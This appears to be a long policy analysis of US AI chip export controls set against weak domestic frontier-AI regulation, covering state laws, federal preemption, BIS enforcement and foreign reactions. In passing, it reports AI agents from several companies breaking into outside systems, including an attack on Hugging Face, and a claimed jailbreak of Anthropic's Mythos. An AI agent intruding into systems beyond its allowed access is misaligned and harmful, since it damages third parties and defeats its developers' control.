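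Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The White House might have opened the plan that way even if no safety advocate had ever mentioned China. But by then Amodei and Aschenbrenner had spent a year telling Americans much the same thing, so the Chinese participant could not easily have cited them as opponents of that view in the American debate.

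## Does the United States limit compute at home as it does abroad?

The United States does not limit compute at home. At the end of 2026, a Chinese company needs American permission to get large numbers of advanced chips, while an American company can use as many as it can pay for. The rules for American developers cover safety plans, incident reports and audits. The binding ones come from the states, whose AI laws the Trump administration has tried to block. Critics conclude that safety can't be the reason for American chip controls.

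### A Chinese buyer and an American developer

Suppose a company in Shenzhen and a company in California each want to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which President Biden briefly required developers to report to the government.

| | Company in Shenzhen | Company in California |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Seller needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | No limit |
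| Buying H200 chips | Seller needs a licence, which BIS decides case by case; total sales to China have a ceiling, and the US government takes 25% | No limit |
| Renting chips in a third country | Licence needed above about 750 H100s | No limit |
| Starting the training run | No American permission needed beyond the chip licences | No permission needed |
| Safety duties under American law | Security procedures as a condition of buying H200s | A published safety plan and incident reports, under state law |
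| Who could stop the run | BIS, by withholding chips | No American official has a power written for the purpose |

BIS has approved more chip sales to Chinese buyers than these rules suggest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it later halted its H200 shipments to China. If Tencent had received 150,000 H200s and run them at 40% of peak speed, it could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days. The licence conditions don't cover what the buyer trains, so the export rules don't single out dangerous training runs in China either.

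### What Washington asks of American developers

The White House wrote its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to give American companies more compute. It recommended faster permits for data centres and chip factories, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving that state AI-related money. It also recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls abroad. Government experts would test advanced models for national-security risks, but the plan did not oblige developers to take part.

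In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a 30-day review of new models' hacking skills before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that this review is also voluntary and that the order disclaims any licensing of AI.

After several companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (Super intelligence is the administration's new term for AI in general.) The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises four things:

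- to monitor its models for dangerous skills and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- to give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- to work with an outside auditor or evaluator
- to have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and see that problems are fixed

According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the one-page agreement is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves".

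The accord does not limit compute. An auditor who thought a training run was dangerous would report to the company's board, and nobody outside the company could stop the run. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, although their companies own much of the computing power that AI developers rent. Still, an outside auditor with real access could learn a lot about a developer's safety work, and the signatories left open the possibility of their promises becoming law.

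### State laws, and the campaign against them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which also requires incident reports.

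California and New York use compute to decide which companies have to report, but neither state limits how much compute a company may use. A California developer that publishes a safety plan, follows it and reports its accidents can train a model of any size.

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the main steps:

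1. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
2. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would lose some federal broadband money.
3. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

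In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its AI Act with a version that relies mostly on notices. It did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

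The most revealing of these episodes is the dispute over a Utah bill, in which the administration opposed even disclosure rules, at least when a state required them. The bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It didn't limit compute. In February 2026 a White House office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, whose sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate.

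Industry groups object mainly to having many different rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued in December that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a fair complaint about laws on chatbots or hiring software, but a much weaker one about laws on frontier developers, because a small business can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

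### Congress after the elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The main bill on frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It comes closest to giving a government official control over training in the United States.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a start-up that spent $2 billion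 on a large model but sold almost nothing would not need an audit.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger existed. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. But the secretary could hardly have suspended OpenAI's work without evidence that something much worse was coming.

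The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, overriding the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new ones, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Trump could veto the bill.

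Congress may tighten the rules on China sooner. In late November, members of both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported the idea. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar American companies from selling China the best chips or letting Chinese customers use them over a network.

A few lawmakers do want to limit compute at home. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and protecting workers and communities. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, so the ban would depend on how a country regulates AI rather than on whether it is a rival. The United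 States does not have such laws today, and probably no other country does either, since they would have to cover matters as varied as electricity bills and union jobs.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The bill also aims to stop superintelligence everywhere through international agreements and export controls, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It answers the charge of inconsistency because it would restrict American developers too.

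Local opposition to data centres has had more success. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict them. New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in June, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the start of July. Much of the concern is about electricity, water and household bills. A local ban doesn't limit how much compute a company uses, because the company can build elsewhere.

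### Compared with China and Europe

China has the strictest checks before release. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they offer an AI service to the public. They had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. But officials assess these services largely for forbidden content, and a company that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to file it. Graylin and Rosenwasser rate most of China's rules as "enforced", meaning that officials apply them, but the rules could still miss a model that could help someone make a virus.

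The European Union's rules fall between the Chinese and American ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of the largest models. Those duties also bind American developers that offer their models in Europe, so some of the strictest binding rules for American companies are the EU's.

Neither China nor the EU puts a ceiling on training compute. China did discourage its laboratories from buying H200s, which left them with less computing power, but it did so to create demand for Chinese chips. The United States is therefore no laxer than either on compute itself, though it is laxer on checks before release. Unlike both, it restricts other countries' compute on a large scale.

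### The charge of inconsistency

The case against the American position is that a government afraid of what a very large training run might produce would restrict such runs everywhere. The largest take place in the United States, where no law restricts them, yet renting a Chinese company even a small fraction of the chips for such a run can require a licence. On this argument, the American government must want something other than safety.

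The charge is hardly controversial as a claim about the government's motives. BIS has always based its controls mainly on concerns about China's military and competition, and Trump opposes slowing AI development. The charge is more awkward for safety advocates who describe export controls as AI safety, because it implies that they have won only the part of their programme that costs American companies least. The controls may still reduce risk, because a government can lower the chance of a catastrophe while thinking only about its rivals, for instance by keeping powerful AI out of careless hands.

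### How race talk weakens domestic rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), legal scholar Gilad Abiri explains why a country might control chips abroad and do little at home. He describes a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that gaining a month of speed always helps national security more than reducing danger through oversight. Officials who accept it see any safety rule as helping the rival. Companies encourage the belief because they want to avoid oversight, and politicians like its simplicity. Each country's deregulation then gives the other a reason to deregulate, leaving both more exposed to accidents and misuse.

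The belief depends on three assumptions, and Abiri disputes all of them:

- **Speed produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That trend has not continued, and the best Chinese models are still about half a year behind. But a lead of half a year is still short, so his conclusion survives even though his figure is out of date.
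- **Rules slow innovation a lot.** Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he points to environmental standards that pushed carmakers towards electric cars. This is plausible for audits and incident reports. A limit on compute is different, because slowing developers down is the point of it.
- **Racing without safeguards makes a country safer.** Abiri thinks that it helps enemies in the near term by leaving disinformation and cyberattacks unchecked. Later it would spread the means to make biological weapons and lead governments to deploy systems they can't control.

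American politics partly fits his account. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their militaries. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws said the United States would lose the race to China without it, but they lost the Senate vote 99 to 1. Arguments about the race have had more influence over the executive branch, where Trump could act without Congress.

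People can also use the language of competition to support regulation. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the FRONTIER Act as a way to "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". China has kept its pre-release checks throughout the competition, so a race doesn't force a government to drop its rules.

### Can the double standard be justified?

More than four years after the first chip export rule, the federal government has no binding safety rule for American frontier developers and has spent the past year fighting the states over theirs. Defenders of the American approach can say that controls abroad had to come first, because BIS could write the October 2022 rule under an existing export law, whereas a permanent domestic rule needed new legislation. This defence was reasonable in 2023, when Biden required American developers to report large training runs and the export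 rule looked like the start of a wider policy. Trump has since revoked the reporting order, and the defence will not be reasonable again until something like the FRONTIER Act becomes law.

They can also say that American companies are subject to other laws. Florida has sued OpenAI over what it calls a defective product, and prosecutors can demand documents or search offices. In June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two of its models. American officials can do few of these things to a laboratory in Hangzhou, so it makes sense for them to rely more on controlling chips there. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the safety case for controlling compute is about harms too large for anyone to compensate. Existing law justifies using different tools at home, but it doesn't justify leaving the government with no way to stop a dangerous run in advance. The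 FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide one.

The most popular defence is that the United States would lose its lead if it limited only its own companies. The formula that converts a compute advantage into months implies that cutting American developers' training compute by a quarter would set them back about six weeks, and cutting it by nine-tenths would set them back nearly 11 months, which is more than the current lead. A fixed ceiling would shrink the lead further each year, because Chinese developers could keep adding compute until they reached it. So the argument is strong against a strict unilateral cap but weak against a modest cut.

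This argument is even weaker as an objection to disclosure and audits, which take up little of a developer's time or compute. Graylin and Rosenwasser also reject the premise that China won't regulate, since it already reviews models before release. They add that Dario Amodei, who had said Anthropic couldn't slow down unless China did, endorsed binding tests in June 2026, along with government power to block unsafe releases. He remains more cautious about a pause in development. Sanders's data-centre bill quotes him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to slow down or pause if other countries did so.

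This last defence also conflicts with the best safety argument for chip controls, which is that a longer lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe. If the United States can't give up any of its lead, the controls provide no extra time for safety work. Anyone who defends the controls on safety grounds therefore has to accept that American companies can give up some of the lead, and mandatory audits would reduce it very little.

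## Who in the US government decides, and does it matter for safety?

The president makes the final decisions on American chip controls, and the Commerce Department runs them day to day through BIS. Other parts of the government can object, and in November 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a major rule that BIS then issued. None of these officials is responsible for preventing AI accidents inside the United States. This matters for safety because it affects which dangers they look for and what makes them relax the controls. But they have powers that no American safety body has. In June 2026 BIS used such powers against Anthropic, which then took two of its most capable models offline everywhere.

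### Who has the legal power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president lasting authority to control exports of civilian technology, mainly for national security and foreign policy reasons. The secretary of commerce exercises most of this authority through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review a company's licence application alongside BIS. If they disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official decides. A department that loses can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

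The Entity List has its own committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury joining where appropriate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Commerce then writes and publishes the rule that adds a name. Other people wrote the November 2026 rule, but it let Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, keep the power to add countries to the group that needs a licence. He has to consult either the secretary of state or the national security adviser first, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

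The president can skip these steps. Former Commerce officials told CBS News that staff sometimes learned of big policy changes from the press (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). One found out from the *New York Times* that the government would let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China, and thought Trump and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had agreed on it between themselves.

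BIS can also act without publishing anything, by sending a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which states that certain sales now need a licence. WilmerHale reports that the November rule added a new "is informed" provision. These letters take effect quickly, and outsiders may never see them.

### What BIS has to work with

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS. Senators who protested said this was 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, which would make the full budget about $190 million. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in one of the two largest alleged smuggling cases, reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, over twenty times the bureau's budget.

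BIS has fewer than 200 special agents to investigate violations of all its controls, including those on chips, and only about a dozen work overseas. It has asked Congress for 290 more, which would more than double the force. Commerce moved some of its existing agents to Secretary Lutnick's personal security detail, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays a report in *The Atlantic*. Two former officials said three or four agents guarded him at a time. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and said the secretary had faced an unusual number of credible threats. Nobody has shown that the transfers delayed a smuggling case.

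The loss of specialists probably did more damage. Matthew Borman, who had worked in the department for more than 30 years, and Eileen Albanese, who ran the office for national-security controls, both left in February 2025, the month Lutnick took over. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled people left over 18 months, including the bureau's main expert on chips. The top career-level posts for licensing and enforcement were both vacant in November 2026. The former officials also said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, insisted on approving even minor decisions himself.

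These officials spoke anonymously, and some may resent the people who replaced their colleagues, but the public record supports one of their main complaints. BIS added no company to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late November 2026, the first gap of a year or more since 2008.

### Why a security agency might be the wrong owner

A BIS licensing officer has to judge who a buyer is, who owns it and whether its chips might end up with an army. These questions are well suited to a front company in Kuala Lumpur, but much less useful for an AI system that its own developers can't control, because the developer may be a respectable company with no foreign ties. For example, checking OpenAI's ownership would not have revealed that its agents were going to break into Hugging Face.

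Another problem is that BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, partly because they contain business secrets. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the public got detailed figures on the nearly 900,000 chips approved for Chinese companies only when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them in November 2026. Investigators need secrecy to track smugglers, but it hinders safety work, which depends on developers learning about each other's accidents.

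Trade policy also affects the controls. The government suspended the Affiliates Rule after a trade agreement with China, and it stopped adding companies to the Entity List at about the same time. A trade truce doesn't make a control less necessary if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, but a president who regards the control as leverage against China will want to trade it for concessions.

The strongest reply is that a safety body would have no way to enforce its judgements. BIS can require a licence at short notice, refuse to grant it and refer offenders to prosecutors. Its agents can inspect a warehouse in Singapore alongside the local police. It also has access to intelligence about front companies and foreign military projects that a civilian testing centre might never see. Congress would need years to build these powers and this access into a new agency. American intelligence agencies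 would also probably learn that a Chinese laboratory was secretly training a dangerous system before safety researchers did.

I think this reply is a good reason to involve the security agencies, but not to let them decide alone. Two episodes from 2026 show how they used their powers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports this as the official account.

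But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so other suppliers were under no public order to stop selling to it. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate the company, which he described as a spin-off of a cloud business owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed has said there was no evidence that it sent chips to China illegally.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

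The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on television that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (AP, *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*). Of the four bodies he named, only State and Defense have permanent seats on the committee that adds names to the Entity List. Bessent also described the policy inaccurately. He said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100, but Trump had approved sales of the H200, which is better, eleven months earlier.

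On 16 November BIS released its rule on remote access to chips and said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called BIS's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented and said it might point to a breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. The rule still went out under Kessler's name, and BIS will have to enforce it.

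Trump acknowledged the quarrel that day. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, 17 months after its agents had inspected the site. It cited a significant risk that they would divert chips, but did not claim that they had. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to many more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues, however, that the separate foreign direct product rule for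 advanced chips already applies worldwide, so the listing should stop Megaspeed from buying the best ones. McGuire's objection therefore seems to matter mainly for less powerful chips.

On the same day, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. Trump had called for his return and took credit for it. Nvidia said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made its directors confident that Huang posed no national-security risk, Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The statement did not identify the officials or their evidence. Trump's investment accounts hold Nvidia shares, although he says independent advisers control them, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang After Trump Pressure Amid China Spy Concerns*.

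Trump attributed the 17-month delay to diplomacy, while the former officials blame Kessler and Lutnick for blocking decisions. The *New York Times* reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China, and a person familiar with the Commerce investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. BIS had not listed any other company for a year either, so the cause was probably not specific to Megaspeed.

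The officials and senators in this dispute argued about China, trade and spying. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, mentioned reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. She complained that Commerce's failures gave away America's "technology advantage in AI", but she did not ask whether the training was safe. The delay still matters to anyone who supports the controls because they give safety researchers more time, since controls can't do that if officials don't enforce them.

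A safety agency would not necessarily have done better. Trump wanted a calm relationship with Beijing, and he would have put the same pressure on any agency whose head he could dismiss. Officials worried about accidents would have asked different questions about Megaspeed, but the decision might have come at the same time.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries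 lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The government has not published the letter, and accounts of what prompted it conflict. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sets them out:

- Another company told officials that it had jailbroken Mythos, meaning that it had got the model past its safety restrictions, and this alarmed them.
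- Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other available models would do the same things.
- At least one security researcher who saw the work said it was defensive research and not a jailbreak.
- A later report, based on a single source, said that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

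There were good reasons to be careful with such a model. Anthropic said a preview version of its strongest model had, on its own, found serious security holes in all the main operating systems and browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of ability reportedly prompted the order.

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when a model needs controls. Officials could ask whether the model gives an enemy anything it couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence relies on this test, because withholding one model achieves little if five others can do the same job. Officials could instead control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. They might choose this second test because nobody can take back an ability after it has spread, and waiting for proof could mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every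 other model can do. But nearly every leading model has some ability that could count as dangerous, so the test could cover almost all of them.

Neither test fits an order about foreigners well. If the danger was that anybody could misuse Mythos, the order was too narrow, because the letter did not require Anthropic to keep the model from Americans. A criminal in Florida can use a jailbroken model to attack a hospital as easily as one in Romania can. The order would have made more sense if officials feared that China would copy the model, but it also shut out British hospitals and Japanese banks, which might have used the model to find holes in their own software. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, the export restriction led it to withdraw the model for everyone.

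The government soon relaxed its position. Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a June legal update from the law firm Mayer Brown, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic released an updated model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, so any remaining restrictions did not prevent its release.

For people worried about catastrophe, this episode is the best evidence for leaving the power with a security agency. BIS made a leading developer withdraw a model at short notice, and nobody else in the federal government had a tool as strong. But BIS acted on a private finding, through a letter that other companies couldn't read, so they learned little about which abilities would trigger the same order. Developers that don't know this can't plan their safety testing around it. They may also become less willing to tell the government what their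 models can do, although the report that started this case came from someone other than the developer.

### Testers without powers

The government does have specialists who could help draw such a line. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick oversees both the testers and the export controllers. He renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems. CAISI tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with the main American developers, and it has examined what some models can do without their safeguards. It can't order a company to change or withdraw a model.

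CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills only a week after Moonshot released the model. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not have got the same results from them.

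According to Hoefer, the government has no published standard that links such findings to consequences. Suppose officials required stronger safeguards before release for any model that could complete the simulated attack in half of its attempts. Based on July's results, the rule would have applied to the best American models but not to Kimi K3. That would be reasonable on safety grounds, since the American models were more dangerous, but awkward for an agency that is supposed to keep America ahead.

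On 4 October 2026 Trump made his main appointment on AI, naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. When the White House accord on AI was signed five days earlier, Trump had said he would name someone to oversee it. Clayton is well placed to learn what Chinese laboratories are doing. On 22 November he confirmed on television that China had obtained top Nvidia chips despite the controls, and on the same day Trump was pressing for Jensen Huang's return. An intelligence chief is a stranger choice for checking whether American companies keep their safety promises, because much of that work is publishing problems so that others can avoid them.

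### What Congress could change

Congress has no regular vote on chip licences. Senators have proposed bills that would let it review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and another that would make the Commerce Department track where chips go, according to ETV Bharat. US law already requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales, which Congress can pass a resolution to block. But the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way. A similar system for chips would probably give lawmakers more information than control. Still, they would have learned about the 900,000 approved chips before the sales could go ahead instead of six months later.

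Some lawmakers have tried to take individual decisions away from Commerce. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed the MEGA Act, which would have restricted Megaspeed immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). BIS listed the company three days after he promoted the bill, so Congress no longer has much reason to pass it. A law about one company is a clumsy way to run export controls, but the proposal shows how little confidence some Republicans had in a department run by their own party.

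Congress and Commerce's inspector general can also investigate. The inspector general opened an evaluation on 20 November of how BIS oversees advanced chips, and Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Three House committees planned to interview Jensen Huang. After Huang returned as Nvidia's CEO, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised that his party would use its full power to investigate (WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both houses in January. The questions so far concern who approved which sales and whether China benefited, so the hearings may lead to stricter enforcement without making anyone responsible for accidents.

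The FRONTIER Act would make the secretary of commerce responsible for issuing emergency orders. But the secretary runs the department that waited 17 months to list Megaspeed and that promotes American exports. A secretary who didn't want to slow an American company down could avoid issuing an order by declining to find the danger imminent. The bill would be safer if a finding by CAISI's testers obliged the secretary to act or publicly explain why not. Export-control officials would still supply the intelligence and enforcement, but they could no longer ignore a warning in private.

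## How do other countries judge American control of chips?

China rejects American chip controls outright, but most governments judge them by how many chips they can still buy, and on what terms. When BIS named five countries as diversion risks in November 2026, none of them defied it. Companies there objected that American-owned competitors need no licence, and officials asked for talks about a rule they had no part in writing. In their first responses, the five governments discussed investment and smuggling but hardly mentioned dangerous AI.

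### Three groups of countries

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, his administration's most ambitious attempt to decide who gets chips. The framework sorted countries into three groups, which journalists called tiers.

| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Norway | No cap. Companies could get blanket permission to build data centres in most other countries |
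| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | BIS would presume refusal |

A company from a middle-group country could get its own, much higher limit if it met American security requirements and human-rights standards. Companies from the top group had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power inside the group and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

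Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, said the new US controls would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while sharing the benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that officials left most countries some access partly to soften the protests of American chip companies. He also cites a Bloomberg report that a broader goal was for the United States and its allies to always have more computing power than everyone else.

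The caps were better suited to that broader goal than to preventing dangerous training. If a middle-group country had put its 50,000 H100s in one place and run them at 40% of peak speed, it could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, in about two months. The caps would have limited each country's share of the world's chips without stopping it from training a very large model.

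### How the middle group took it

The framework split the European Union, placing ten members in the top group and seventeen in the middle one, although goods move freely between them. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish politicians protested too. Poland spent a larger share of its income on defence in 2024 than any other NATO member, yet it was placed in a lower group than Spain, which spent the smallest share of any member with an army.

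Neutral Switzerland was also in the middle group, although its national supercomputer already ran on more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. India was the only member of the Quad (its security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia) in the middle group rather than the top one. The Indian government was planning to buy only about 10,000 chips for its national AI programme at the time, so the cap would mainly have affected the large private data centres that Indian companies hoped to build later.

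The Gulf states bargained with the United States for chips. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already begun removing Chinese equipment to satisfy American officials. Those officials were seeking a deal in which the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would get chips if their data centres gave up Chinese technology, and Farrell describes the framework as a looser, worldwide version of that deal. In May 2025 President Trump visited both countries and announced large AI projects. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The framework would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country a tenth of that number over three years.

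BIS dropped the framework the same week, just before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by lowering them to second-tier status, much as the Europeans had argued. Farrell had predicted in January that the plan would work only if five assumptions proved right: more computing power would keep producing better AI, powerful AI would arrive soon, export controls would be enforceable, BIS would be able to run the scheme, and the Trump administration would want it. The administration did not want it, and BIS dropped it before the other four assumptions could be tested.

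### Five countries on a list

Eighteen months later, BIS ranked countries again. Its November 2026 rule singled out Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the framework's middle group.

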